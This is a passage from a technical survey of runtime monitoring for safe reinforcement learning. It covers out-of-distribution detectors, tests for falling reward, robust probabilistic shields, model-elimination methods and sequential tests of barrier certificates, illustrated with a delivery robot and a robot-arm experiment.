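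Cutting the slack to 0.01 would detect the steady 0.12 after 100 steps, but it would also cause more false alarms, because the total built up by a healthy robot's chance variations would shrink more slowly. The right settings depend on the scale of the errors. Danesh and Fern applied CUSUM to the average prediction error of five models, with a slack of 0.0018 and an alarm level of 0.01.

### OOD-RL-Bench

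In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulation in which a policy lands a spacecraft by firing a left, right or main engine, or none. The policy observes eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. They used a policy that already landed well and kept it fixed. They fitted each detector to 30 clean runs and tested it on 20 faulty runs per fault. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166, leaving up to 334 steps to detect it.

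Five of the faults altered the recorded observations: added noise, readings that dropped to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift of all readings, and a delay. The other four acted on the live simulation. One made the engines repeat an old command. The other three enlarged the spacecraft's movement, one at every step, one by an amount that grew gradually over 200 steps, and one only when the policy fired the main engine.

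The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean step. Suppose the faulty steps score 3, 5 and 9, and the clean steps score 1, 4 and 6. The faulty step has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A detector that is no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

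Detector scores can drift during a flight even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the steps before and after a fault began can make a detector look better than it is. Mittag and colleagues checked for this by comparing early and late steps of clean runs. A detector called Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast similar trajectories separate, got an AUROC of 0.812 even though these runs contained no fault. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same-numbered step of a clean run that had the same random seed. With this matched-time comparison, the Lyapunov detector's average over the nine faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while the PEDM average fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

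| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay (steps) | Clean steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38% |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163.1 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 | 74% |
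| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 81% |

A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. Even the best averages are modest because a PEDM threshold low enough to flag 95% of faulty steps would also flag more than a third of clean ones (last column). The results behind these averages differ widely between faults.

| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay of any detector |
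|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift of readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Engines repeat a command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 |
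| Gradually larger movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Larger movements, main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 |

Faults in the readings were easy to detect, except for the delay. The engine fault, a stuck command, was also fairly easy to detect. But the density detector responded to the unusual positions the fault pushed the spacecraft into, which may be too late in a safety application.

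The change tied to the main engine was the hardest to detect, probably in part because its effect is diluted. The fault has no direct effect on steps where the main engine is off, but the benchmark counts every step after the onset as faulty. Dilution can also prevent an alarm for the delivery robot. Suppose the robot brakes at every twentieth step, and worn brakes raise the prediction error to 0.50 at those steps, while it stays at 0.10 elsewhere. The average error is then 0.12. In the CUSUM above, each braking step adds 0.35, and the next seven ordinary steps remove it. A separate CUSUM that includes only braking steps would reach 0.35, 0.70 and 1.05, and raise the alarm at the third braking step.

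### How the threshold rule produced the delays

PEDM had the best ranking but the longest average delay because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold differently. They used a high percentile of the clean scores for most detectors, but for PEDM they used the highest score in a separate set of clean runs. Many faulty steps scored above their clean counterparts but below that maximum. PEDM didn't raise an alarm in any of the 20 runs with the main-engine fault.

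The same team's follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), removed this difference by setting nearly every threshold, including PEDM's, at the 95th percentile of clean scores. PEDM's average delay there was 12.5 steps. The follow-up used other tasks and fewer faults, so the two delays aren't directly comparable, but the threshold probably accounts for much of the gap.

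Those quick alarms come with false alarms. A 95th-percentile threshold flags about 5% of clean steps, or 25 in a healthy run of 500. If false alarms were independent, the first would come after about 20 steps even without a fault, and the study would count it as a detection if it came after the onset. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the gaps between them are longer. False alarms may also explain some of the short delays in the table above. CUSUM was fastest on the main-engine fault, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.470, so its scores were no higher on faulty steps than on clean ones.

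The size of the fault also affects detection. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but it fell to 0.608 when they were only 15% larger than normal.

### Beyond one simulated task

OOD-RL-Bench's published results come from one policy on one simple task, with faults that start at a known time. The researchers present them as a demonstration of the framework, not as a general ranking.

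The follow-up gives some evidence of which results from the first study carry over. It tests 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. Only four faults could be set up properly in all six tasks: noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift, and a stuck actuator. The delay and the action-tied change, the hardest faults in the first study, each failed the team's checks for inclusion in four tasks, so there is still little evidence on them.

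On those four faults, PEDM averaged 0.917 and time-series features 0.898, but which did better depended on the task. Time-series features did better on LunarLander (0.913 against 0.885) and much worse on Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed pendulum (0.698 against 0.904). CUSUM again did poorly, averaging 0.740. It summed deviations in the raw readings, which also vary a lot in normal operation. Prediction errors, which Danesh and Fern used, are probably a better input.

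The team's own detector, ACTI, had the highest average, 0.958. It combines a model that predicts the next state with one that works backwards to the previous state. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version without the backward model, which showed no significant difference in AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Simpler features helped more than the backward model. Averaging the score over 20 steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at medium fault sizes, but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Comparing each score with the clean average for the same step of the episode added 0.009 to AUROC and shortened the delay by 16 steps.

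Adding the action to the model's inputs gave a gain of only 0.010. An early trial with one policy had suggested a gain of 0.09, but it didn't match clean and faulty steps by time. A team testing detectors on its own system could easily make the same mistake.

### Tests for falling reward

None of the 15 detectors uses the reward, so a change in the reward alone does not affect their scores. Older work tests the reward directly. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) use recorded episodes of a fixed policy to test whether its recent rewards have fallen.

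Comparing average rewards is the obvious test, but it wastes information when some steps are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor instead compute a weighted sum

$$s=\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}X$$

where $X$ is the list of rewards, $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the rewards at different steps. They raise an alarm when $s$ is too low. If rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fall more often.

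Suppose an episode has two independent steps, whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both rewards fall by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is 10.05, so the fall is 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted test gives the steps weights of 1 and 0.01. Its sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so the fall is one standard deviation. The plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes to give equally strong evidence.

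Repeating a test many times per episode raises the chance of a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor control this by drawing whole episodes at random from the clean record, joining them together and running the full schedule of tests on the result. They repeat this many times and set the threshold so that 5% of these artificial histories cross it. The method doesn't require the steps within an episode to be independent, and the actual false-alarm rates were close to 5%.

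In a pendulum-balancing task, the researchers raised the penalty for effort to as much as three times its original value. The test on the plain average still missed the change, while the weighted tests detected it in every run, usually within a few episodes. When they shortened the pole, the average reward went up, but the weighted test raised an alarm because reward fell at the steps with the largest weights. Lengthening the pole raised reward at those steps, and the weighted test failed. Running it alongside two standard tests gave reasonable results in every case.

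Reward is an unreliable signal of change in a safety-constrained system, because a change can raise the cost without lowering the reward. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 10 per delivery, minus 1 for every minute it takes. As its brakes wear, it slows down less around people, and a delivery takes 3.9 minutes instead of 4. Its reward rises from 6.0 to 6.1, while its mean cost rises from 1.5 to 4, twice the limit. The penalty $\lambda$ would have discouraged this during training, but it has no effect once the policy stops learning.

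Greenberg and Mannor's test works on any signal that repeats by episode, so engineers can apply it to cost and look for a rise. Rare costs make this harder, because if no reference episode has a cost at step 3, for example, the variance there is zero and $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't exist. Adding up the cost over blocks of steps reduces the problem. When 95% of episodes have no cost, counting the episodes that do may work just as well.

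### Choosing detectors and thresholds

A team should write down the faults it expects before it chooses a detector, because no detector was best for all of them. For the delivery robot, the list might look like this:

| Fault | What to monitor | Best AUROC on the most similar LunarLander fault |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or missing distance readings | Patterns over time | 0.998 or higher |
| A sudden large offset in the readings | Single observations | 0.997 |
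| Worn brakes | Prediction error several steps ahead, added up with CUSUM | 0.869 |
| Late camera images | Timestamps on the images | 0.697 |
| One manoeuvre that goes wrong | Prediction error, added up separately for each action | 0.636 |
| Busier corridors | Costly episodes | No similar fault |

The suggestions for the last four rows go beyond what the benchmark tested. A timestamp is worth adding because it measures the delay directly, and the best learned detector of delays was only moderately better than chance.

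The threshold should depend on how many false alarms staff can handle. One way to set it is to use the highest score seen in 99 clean episodes. A new clean episode then has a 1% chance of exceeding it, provided it resembles those 99. At 50 deliveries a day, that is one false alarm every two days from one detector, and up to three a day from six. For all six together to average at most one a week, each can raise only one false alarm per 2,100 episodes, so the same method needs 2,099 clean episodes.

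Some detectors need a larger share of the false-alarm allowance than others. Brakes wear over weeks, so a brake detector can have a strict threshold and collect evidence over many deliveries. A sudden sensor failure near a person needs a response within a few steps, which may justify more false alarms.

The team should then introduce each fault deliberately, at the smallest size that matters for safety, and measure how often the detector finds it. If a braking delay of 0.3 seconds is enough to push the robot's mean cost above 2, the team should test that delay, because a detector that catches a two-second delay could still miss the shorter one.

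### Harmless and dangerous changes

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unusual the situation is, which is not the same as how dangerous it is. If the staff change from blue uniforms to green, every camera image with a person in it is unfamiliar, but the robot may behave as well as before. A floor polish that lengthens its stopping distance by 20 centimetres is barely visible in any one reading, and could push it over its cost limit. (A later section describes a diabetes study that tested safety on patients outside the training data.)

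How easily a fault can be detected seems to be a poor guide to how much damage it does. On LunarLander, Danesh and Fern found that sensor noise reduced the average reward from 213.5 to 185.8 (13%), while altered engine power reduced it to 81.0 (62%). In OOD-RL-Bench, noise was among the easiest faults to detect, and changes in how the spacecraft moves were among the harder ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies set their fault sizes differently and both percentages measure lost reward.

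Treating every unfamiliar state as unsafe can keep a system from doing its job. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe, a filter that does this, on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the arm's model, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the methods they compared, but it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled.

Their own method asks how bad things could be if the model is as wrong as it has recently been. It starts from a learned safety estimate $V$, where lower is more dangerous, and replaces the value at the predicted state $\hat z$ with the lowest value nearby:

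$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z)$$

The radius $q$ grows when recent prediction errors are large, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose the delivery robot must stay 0.5 metres from people, and its predictions have been off by up to 0.2 metres. That error is harmless if the nearest person is 3 metres away, since the worst case is 2.8 metres. At 0.6 metres, the worst case is 0.4 metres and the robot should act. In the disturbed simulation, this method completed the task more often than the others. However, the radius grows only after errors have occurred, and Cao and Bansal offer no formal guarantee of safety.

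After an alarm, engineers can sort harmless changes from dangerous ones by reproducing the new condition in a simulator and measuring the cost again, as they did before release. The assumptions behind a safety proof need a separate test, because a change may break one without affecting the cost. If the change proves harmless, engineers can add the new runs to the clean data and refit the detector, so that green uniforms stop causing alarms. Refitting on a schedule without that check is risky. If the brakes wear a little each week and the team refits every Monday, the detector learns to treat each week's wear as normal and may never raise an alarm. The team can prevent this by also comparing new runs against the original clean ones.

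## Checking the models and certificates behind a safety claim

Some safety claims rest on a calculation. A shield blocks actions whose computed risk is too high, and a barrier certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set. Both depend on assumptions about how the environment behaves, so the claim can be false even if the calculation is correct. Change detectors can miss a wrong assumption because it may have been wrong from the start.

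### How a shield computes risk

A typical shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and works backwards. Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe, and $V_0$ is 0 in every other state. For safe states and $k\ge 1$,

$$V_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s'),\qquad V_k(s)=\min_a V_k(s,a)$$

The shield allows action $a$ if $V_h(s,a)$ is at most a threshold $\theta$, where $h$ is the lookahead.

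Suppose the delivery robot comes up behind a person standing in a corridor. It can wait, which carries no risk, or squeeze past. Squeezing past breaks the robot's constraint only if the person steps into its path. If the person stays put, the robot can avoid further risk by waiting, so the computed risk of squeezing past is the probability $p$ that the person steps into its path.

The threshold is 5%, so if the model has $p=3\%$ and the true value is 10%, a shield working as designed allows an action with twice the permitted risk. At 50 deliveries a day, with one such pass in each, the engineers would expect 1.5 violations a day and get 5.

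Chance alone can produce an error of this size. Suppose the engineers estimated $p$ from 30 recorded passes. If the true value is 10%, there is an 18% chance that at most one person stepped out in those passes, which would give an estimate of 3.3% or less.

### Shields built from probability intervals

One remedy is to give the shield a range for each probability instead of a single estimate, computed from counts with the Clopper–Pearson method. If one person steps out in 30 passes, the 95% range for $p$ is 0.1% to 17.2%. A robust shield uses the most dangerous value in the range, here 17.2%, so it blocks the pass. If 15 people step out in 500 passes, the range is 1.7% to 4.9%, and the shield allows the pass.

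Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy their shield allows meets the safety target. To be 95% confident that all the ranges are right at once, they need each range to be wider than an ordinary 95% range.

Counts alone can't prove that an outcome never happens, so the team needs either a list of the possible outcomes or an assumed minimum probability for each. If an action leads to the same next state in all $N$ samples, the lower confidence bound on that state's probability is $(\tau/2)^{1/N}$, where $\tau$ is the permitted error. With an assumed minimum of 1%, a bound above 99% rules out a second outcome, because its probability would have to be below the minimum. This takes 368 samples with $\tau=5\%$. In a model with 100 states and 4 actions, dividing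 the 5% among 40,000 possible transitions raises the number to 1,422 for each action in each state. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% would violate the assumption and could go undetected.

The shield also keeps track of risk already taken. It starts each episode with a violation budget, and allows an action only if the worst-case average of the budgets after it is no higher than the current budget. A violation counts as a budget of 1. Suppose the budget is 5% and squeezing past has a worst-case risk of 3%. The budget $v$ that remains if nothing goes wrong must satisfy

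$$0.03\times 1+0.97\,v\le 0.05$$

so $v$ is at most 2.1%, which is too little for a second pass. A shield that ignored past risk would allow a 3% pass every time, and ten passes would carry a total risk of 26%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples of every action in every state. The interval shields met the safety target wherever the team could build them. A shield built from single estimates often missed the target with small and moderate samples, although it tended to earn more reward. On one version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no interval shield could meet the target.

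The paper plots these results as averages over three training runs, with 15 episodes per evaluation. Fifteen episodes without a violation support only the claim that the violation rate is under 18%, so the proof is stronger evidence for the shield than the test.

### Learning the shield while the system acts

Sampling is easy in a simulator that can start from any state, but a real robot has to collect its data by acting. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the ranges from the training episodes and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. Their method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

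A robust shield can prevent the robot from collecting the data that would correct an overestimated risk. Suppose the estimated risk of squeezing past is between 0.1% and 17.2%, so the shield blocks the move. The robot then collects no more data about squeezing past, and the block stays in place even if the true risk is 1%. An underestimated risk eventually gets corrected, because the violations enter the data.

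One solution is an optimistic shield, which uses the least dangerous value in each range. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. Brorholt and colleagues mostly used robust shields, but had the system pick a random action at 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. These random actions provide the missing data but expose the system to some unshielded risk during training.

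They ran each configuration 100 times on five simulated tasks and used the true model to compute how often the final policies became unsafe. On an aircraft task, where another plane changes altitude at random, the threshold was 5% but the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The shield checks each state separately, without budgeting for risk already taken. If no action meets the threshold, it allows any action within one percentage point of the safest. It mostly used this fallback rule on the aircraft task. Engineers who rely on a shield should therefore log how often no action meets the threshold, because in those states the shield only restricts the system to the least unsafe actions available.

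Robust ranges didn't always give safer policies either. On the same task, the system settled early on a mediocre route. Frequent visits narrowed the ranges along that route, so it looked safer than routes with little data, and the shield then kept the system on it.

The calculation leaves out any risk beyond the lookahead, however good the probabilities are. In the crossroads task, the system chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with higher rewards, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the gravity task, it earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that it must not fall into.

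| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On crossroads, lookaheads of 6, 50 and 75 gave the same result, so a team that tried only those values might have concluded that the setting didn't matter.

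The best interval between updates also depended on the task. Recomputing the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes on the aircraft task from 7.0% to 12.9%. On the gravity task, it lowered the share from 8.2% to 0.0%, but the reward also fell from 12.92 to −2.32.

Both methods assume that the true probabilities stay fixed. Extra data narrows the ranges, but it doesn't help if the corridors have changed since it was collected. Suppose a shield uses a single estimate of 3%, based on people stepping out in 15 of 500 passes, and the true rate rises to 10% when a school group starts visiting. If the engineers add new passes to the old ones, the estimate will take about 200 more passes to reach 5%, and about 20 of those will be violations.

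### Discarding models that the data contradict

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, because designers may not know in advance which one is right. Each candidate has equations for the environment, a rule for choosing actions, and a formal proof that the rule keeps the system safe if the equations hold. A theorem prover turns each candidate $m$ into two quick checks. $\text{safe}_m(s,a)$ tests whether the rule permits action $a$ in state $s$, and $\text{fits}_m(s,a,s')$ tests whether the next state $s'$ is consistent with the equations.

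At each step the algorithm removes the candidates that the last observation contradicts, and allows only actions that are safe under all the rest:

$$M_{t+1}=\{m\in M_t:\text{fits}_m(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\}$$

$$A_t=\{a:\text{safe}_m(s_t,a)\text{ for every }m\in M_t\}$$

If one candidate is accurate, the system never becomes unsafe. The accurate candidate always fits the observations, so the algorithm never removes it. Every allowed action is therefore safe under the accurate candidate, and so safe in reality.

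Suppose the delivery robot has 1 metre to stop, and the three candidate values for its braking deceleration are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 metres per second squared. A robot with speed $v$ and deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so the corresponding speed limits are 2.0, 1.41 and 1.0 metres per second. The robot has to obey the lowest. It then brakes for 0.2 seconds. Its speed should fall by 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1 metres per second, depending on which candidate is correct, and the measured fall is 0.2. This rules out the other two candidates, so the limit rises to 1.41 metres per second.

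Every false candidate model that remains restricts the system needlessly, so Fulton and Platzer also describe a version favouring actions that will distinguish between the candidates. Engineers can add candidates by changing an existing model and its proof together, for example by introducing a disturbance or letting a fixed obstacle move.

In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. The algorithm had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes and earned more reward than an earlier method that used one model, which had 204 crashes. The experiments were designed for cases where the true model is among the candidates, so they don't show what happens when it is missing.

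The safety proof doesn't cover the case where all the candidate models are wrong. Suppose a spill has reduced the real braking to 0.3. The test stop would slow the robot by 0.06, which doesn't match the prediction of any of the three candidates, so the algorithm would remove them all. Every action would then count as "safe under every remaining model", because no models remain. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm, followed literally, would let the robot drive at any speed. Engineers have to add a rule that raises an alarm and hands control to a fallback controller when the set of models is empty.

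That rule may come too late if the first hard stop happens near a person. At 1.0 metre per second, which all three candidates permit, the robot would need 1.67 metres to stop on the spill. Testing the brakes in an empty corridor at the start of each shift is safer.

A false model can also go undetected because the data haven't yet tested the part that is wrong. If the brakes work normally at low speed but decelerate the robot at only 0.7 when it is travelling at 1.41 metres per second, the test stop at 1.0 would not rule out the middle candidate. The robot would then speed up to its new limit, where it needs 1.43 metres to stop.

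The opposite mistake is to discard the accurate model because of one bad sensor reading. The algorithm never restores a discarded candidate, so the guarantee no longer holds for the rest of the run. Allowing for more measurement error makes this less likely, but the algorithm then keeps false candidates for longer.

### Barrier certificates

A single observation can contradict a model only if the model rules that observation out. If a person steps into the robot's path, that is consistent with a model that assigns the event a 3% probability and with one that assigns it 10%. Testing claims about probabilities requires evidence from many steps, and a barrier certificate gives engineers one number to track at each step.

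A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use the standard three conditions for a system that moves partly at random:

- $B(x)\ge 0$ in every state.
- $B(x)\ge 1$ in every state outside the safe set.
- $\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\le B(x)$ in every safe state, so the expected value never rises.

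If all three hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most $B(x_0)$, the value of $B$ at the start. To see why, suppose $B(x_0)=0.1$, and stop each run when it leaves the safe set. The average of $B$ over all runs can't rise above 0.1. Since $B$ is at least 1 for each run that has left and never negative for the others, at most 10% of runs can have left.

One of the paper's test systems has a single variable $x$, which must stay between −1 and 1, and moves according to

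$$x_{t+1}=(0.5+1.5\,\xi_t)\,x_t\,(1-x_t^2)$$

where $\xi_t$ is random and uniform between −1 and 1. The function $B(x)=x^2$ meets the first two conditions. For the third, the average of $(0.5+1.5\xi)^2$ is $0.25+2.25/3=1$, so the expected next value is $x^2(1-x^2)^2$, which is never more than $x^2$. A run that starts at $x=0.4$ therefore has at most a 16% chance of ever leaving. (In fact it can't leave, because the next value of $x$ is always between −0.77 and 0.77. A certificate gives an upper limit, which may be far from the true probability.)

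The third condition depends on both the policy and the environment, so a change in either can break it. A neural network barrier may also fail the condition from the start, in states that the training data barely covered. Failure in a single state invalidates the certificate. In another test system, after the team added a disturbance, $B$ was 0.1986 at one point while its expected next value was 0.2032. The team calculated that point from the system's equations. Engineers who don't have the equations can only watch how $B$ changes as the system runs.

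### Monitors for deterministic systems

In a system without randomness, the expected next value is the next value, so the first forbidden rise in $B$ proves the certificate wrong. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger built two monitors on this principle in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2025). CertPM raises an alarm when the system breaks the safety property or a condition of its certificate. PredPM estimates the time until such a violation and raises an alarm if that time is too short. The data from these alarms then help retrain the policy and the certificate offline.

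The same rule would be useless for the one-variable system above. Although the certificate is valid, $B$ has a 33% chance of rising at the next step from $x=0.1$, and it can almost quadruple, from 0.010 to 0.039. CertPM and PredPM suit systems that engineers can treat as deterministic, where the monitors don't need to accumulate evidence. When motion is random, a monitor has to distinguish a run of bad luck from a real rise in the expected value.

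### A sequential test of the certificate

Cao and colleagues' test accumulates evidence during an episode and can raise an alarm at any step. It starts from the change in the barrier value:

$$\delta_{t+1}=B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)$$

If the certificate is valid, the expected change is zero or negative, whatever has happened so far. The test works like a gambler who bets that $B$ will rise. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake $\lambda_t\ge 0$ from past data only. After the step, it computes

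$$E_{t+1}=1+\lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}$$

This factor is above 1 if $B$ rose and below 1 if it fell. Under a valid certificate its expected value is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The stake also can't exceed $1/B(x_t)$, which keeps the factor from becoming negative because $B$ can't fall below zero.

The evidence is the product of the factors so far:

$$M_t=E_1\times E_2\times\dots\times E_t,\qquad M_0=1$$

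Suppose $B$ goes from 0.10 to 0.14, 0.13 and 0.20, and the stake is always 5. The factors are 1.20, 0.95 and 1.35, so the evidence after three steps is their product, 1.54. The gambler could easily have turned 1 into 1.54 by luck.

A result called Ville's inequality determines how much would be too much. If the certificate is valid, then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t M_t\ge\frac1\alpha\Big)\le\alpha$$

The reasoning is the same as for the barrier. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average fortune still can't exceed 1, so at most one run in 20 can reach 20. The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.05$.

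The limit on false alarms covers the whole episode, however often the monitor checks. Repeated testing normally requires a correction, as it did for candidate policies and for the tests of falling reward, but this monitor doesn't need one. Unlike CUSUM and most other detectors, it also doesn't need a set of clean runs for choosing the threshold. Cao and colleagues didn't include CUSUM in their main comparison, so there is no result showing whether CUSUM or their monitor detects an invalid certificate sooner.

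### Direct and adaptive bets

The simplest choice is always to stake the maximum, $\lambda_t=1/B(x_t)$. Each factor then equals $B(x_{t+1})/B(x_t)$, and everything in the product cancels except the first and last values:

$$M_t=\frac{B(x_t)}{B(x_0)}$$

This direct version raises an alarm when $B$ reaches $B(x_0)/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 0.40 for a run that starts at $B(x_0)=0.02$ and 2.0 for one that starts at 0.10. But $B$ is only required to be at least 1 outside the safe set, so in the second run the system may leave the safe set before the alarm, and $B$ may never reach 2.0. The direct version therefore works poorly for starting states where $B(x_0)$ is high and the certificate's guarantee is weakest.

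The direct version also loses evidence whenever $B$ falls. Cao and colleagues' adaptive version avoids some of this loss by adjusting the stake to recent changes:

$$S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+\delta_t,\qquad Q_t=\gamma Q_{t-1}+\delta_t^2$$

$$\lambda_t=\min\Big\{\max\Big(\frac{S_t}{Q_t+\varepsilon},0\Big),\;U,\;\frac{1}{B(x_t)}\Big\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $U=100$ caps the stake. If $B$ has mostly been falling, the sum $S_t$ is negative, so the stake is zero and the evidence doesn't change. With $\gamma=0.92$, a change from 20 steps ago has about a fifth of the weight of the latest one.

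Suppose $B$ falls from 0.10 to 0.02 in eight equal steps, stays there for 50 steps, and then begins to rise by 0.002 per step because the environment has changed. The direct version still raises no alarm until $B$ reaches 2.0. The adaptive version stakes nothing during the fall. The first rise, to 0.022, makes $S_t$ positive, and the monitor stakes the maximum from then on. The evidence is then $B(x_t)/0.022$, so the alarm comes when $B$ reaches 0.44.

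The forgetting factor is essential in this example. With $\gamma=1$, $S_t$ would equal $B(x_t)-B(x_0)$, and the monitor would stake nothing until $B$ had climbed back above 0.10. Setting $\gamma=1$ also led to far fewer alarms under invalid certificates in the paper's tests. The adaptive version isn't always faster than the direct one, and it has little advantage if a sharp rise immediately follows a fall.

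### Results on simulated systems

Cao and colleagues tested both versions from 1,000 start states, with 1,000 runs from each and $\alpha=5\%$. Runs lasted up to 400 steps. The table gives the alarm rate from the start state with the most alarms, and the share of start states where more than 5% of runs raised an alarm:

| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate, direct | Highest alarm rate, adaptive | Starts above 5%, direct | Starts above 5%, adaptive |
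|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | Valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with a disturbance | Invalid | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Learned policy and barrier | Invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

Both versions kept false alarms under 5% from every start state. With the disturbance, the direct version detected the problem every time from start states where $B$ was only 0.001 but did badly from most others. The adaptive version covered about four-fifths of the start states on both systems.

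The alarm threshold can change during an episode. Cao and colleagues also tried a "patient" threshold, which starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$, and an "impatient" one, which starts low and rises to $1/\alpha$. The patient threshold prevents alarms from brief disturbances early in a run and still keeps the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$. The impatient one gives earlier alarms but doesn't guarantee that rate.

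With the patient threshold and adaptive bets, the monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of all runs of the disturbed oscillator, and none left the safe set. These alarms were still correct detections, because the monitor tests for a rise in the expected value and the disturbance had caused one. The certificate no longer justified the safety claim, even though the system happened to stay safe. By the same standard, the other 52.73% of runs were missed detections.

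Because the policy was harmless, operators may still think nearly half the runs were stopped unnecessarily. The alarms disappeared after the team retrained the barrier on data from the changed system, but an alarm alone doesn't show whether operators need a new policy or only a new certificate. On the system with a learned policy and barrier, by contrast, 42.88% of runs left the safe set, and stopping at the alarm cut this to 22.69%.

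### The robot-arm experiment

The most realistic test used a simulated robot arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. The team trained one barrier per task on 20 runs without faults, then introduced six faults and did 30 runs with each. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

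| Fault | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without the stop | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| 90° rotation, small commands ignored | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Steady push of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady push of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |

Over all 180 faulty runs, stopping at the alarm cut the share of unsafe runs from 46.11% (83 runs) to 10.56% (19 runs). When an alarm came before an exit, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Computing the barrier and the test at each step took 0.43 of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

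Many of the remaining failures happened too fast for the test. With the strong push on the drawer task, and with the two larger rotations on the bowl task, the arm often left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had built up. A simple limit on how far the arm may move from its planned path might catch such faults sooner, because it doesn't depend on accumulated evidence.

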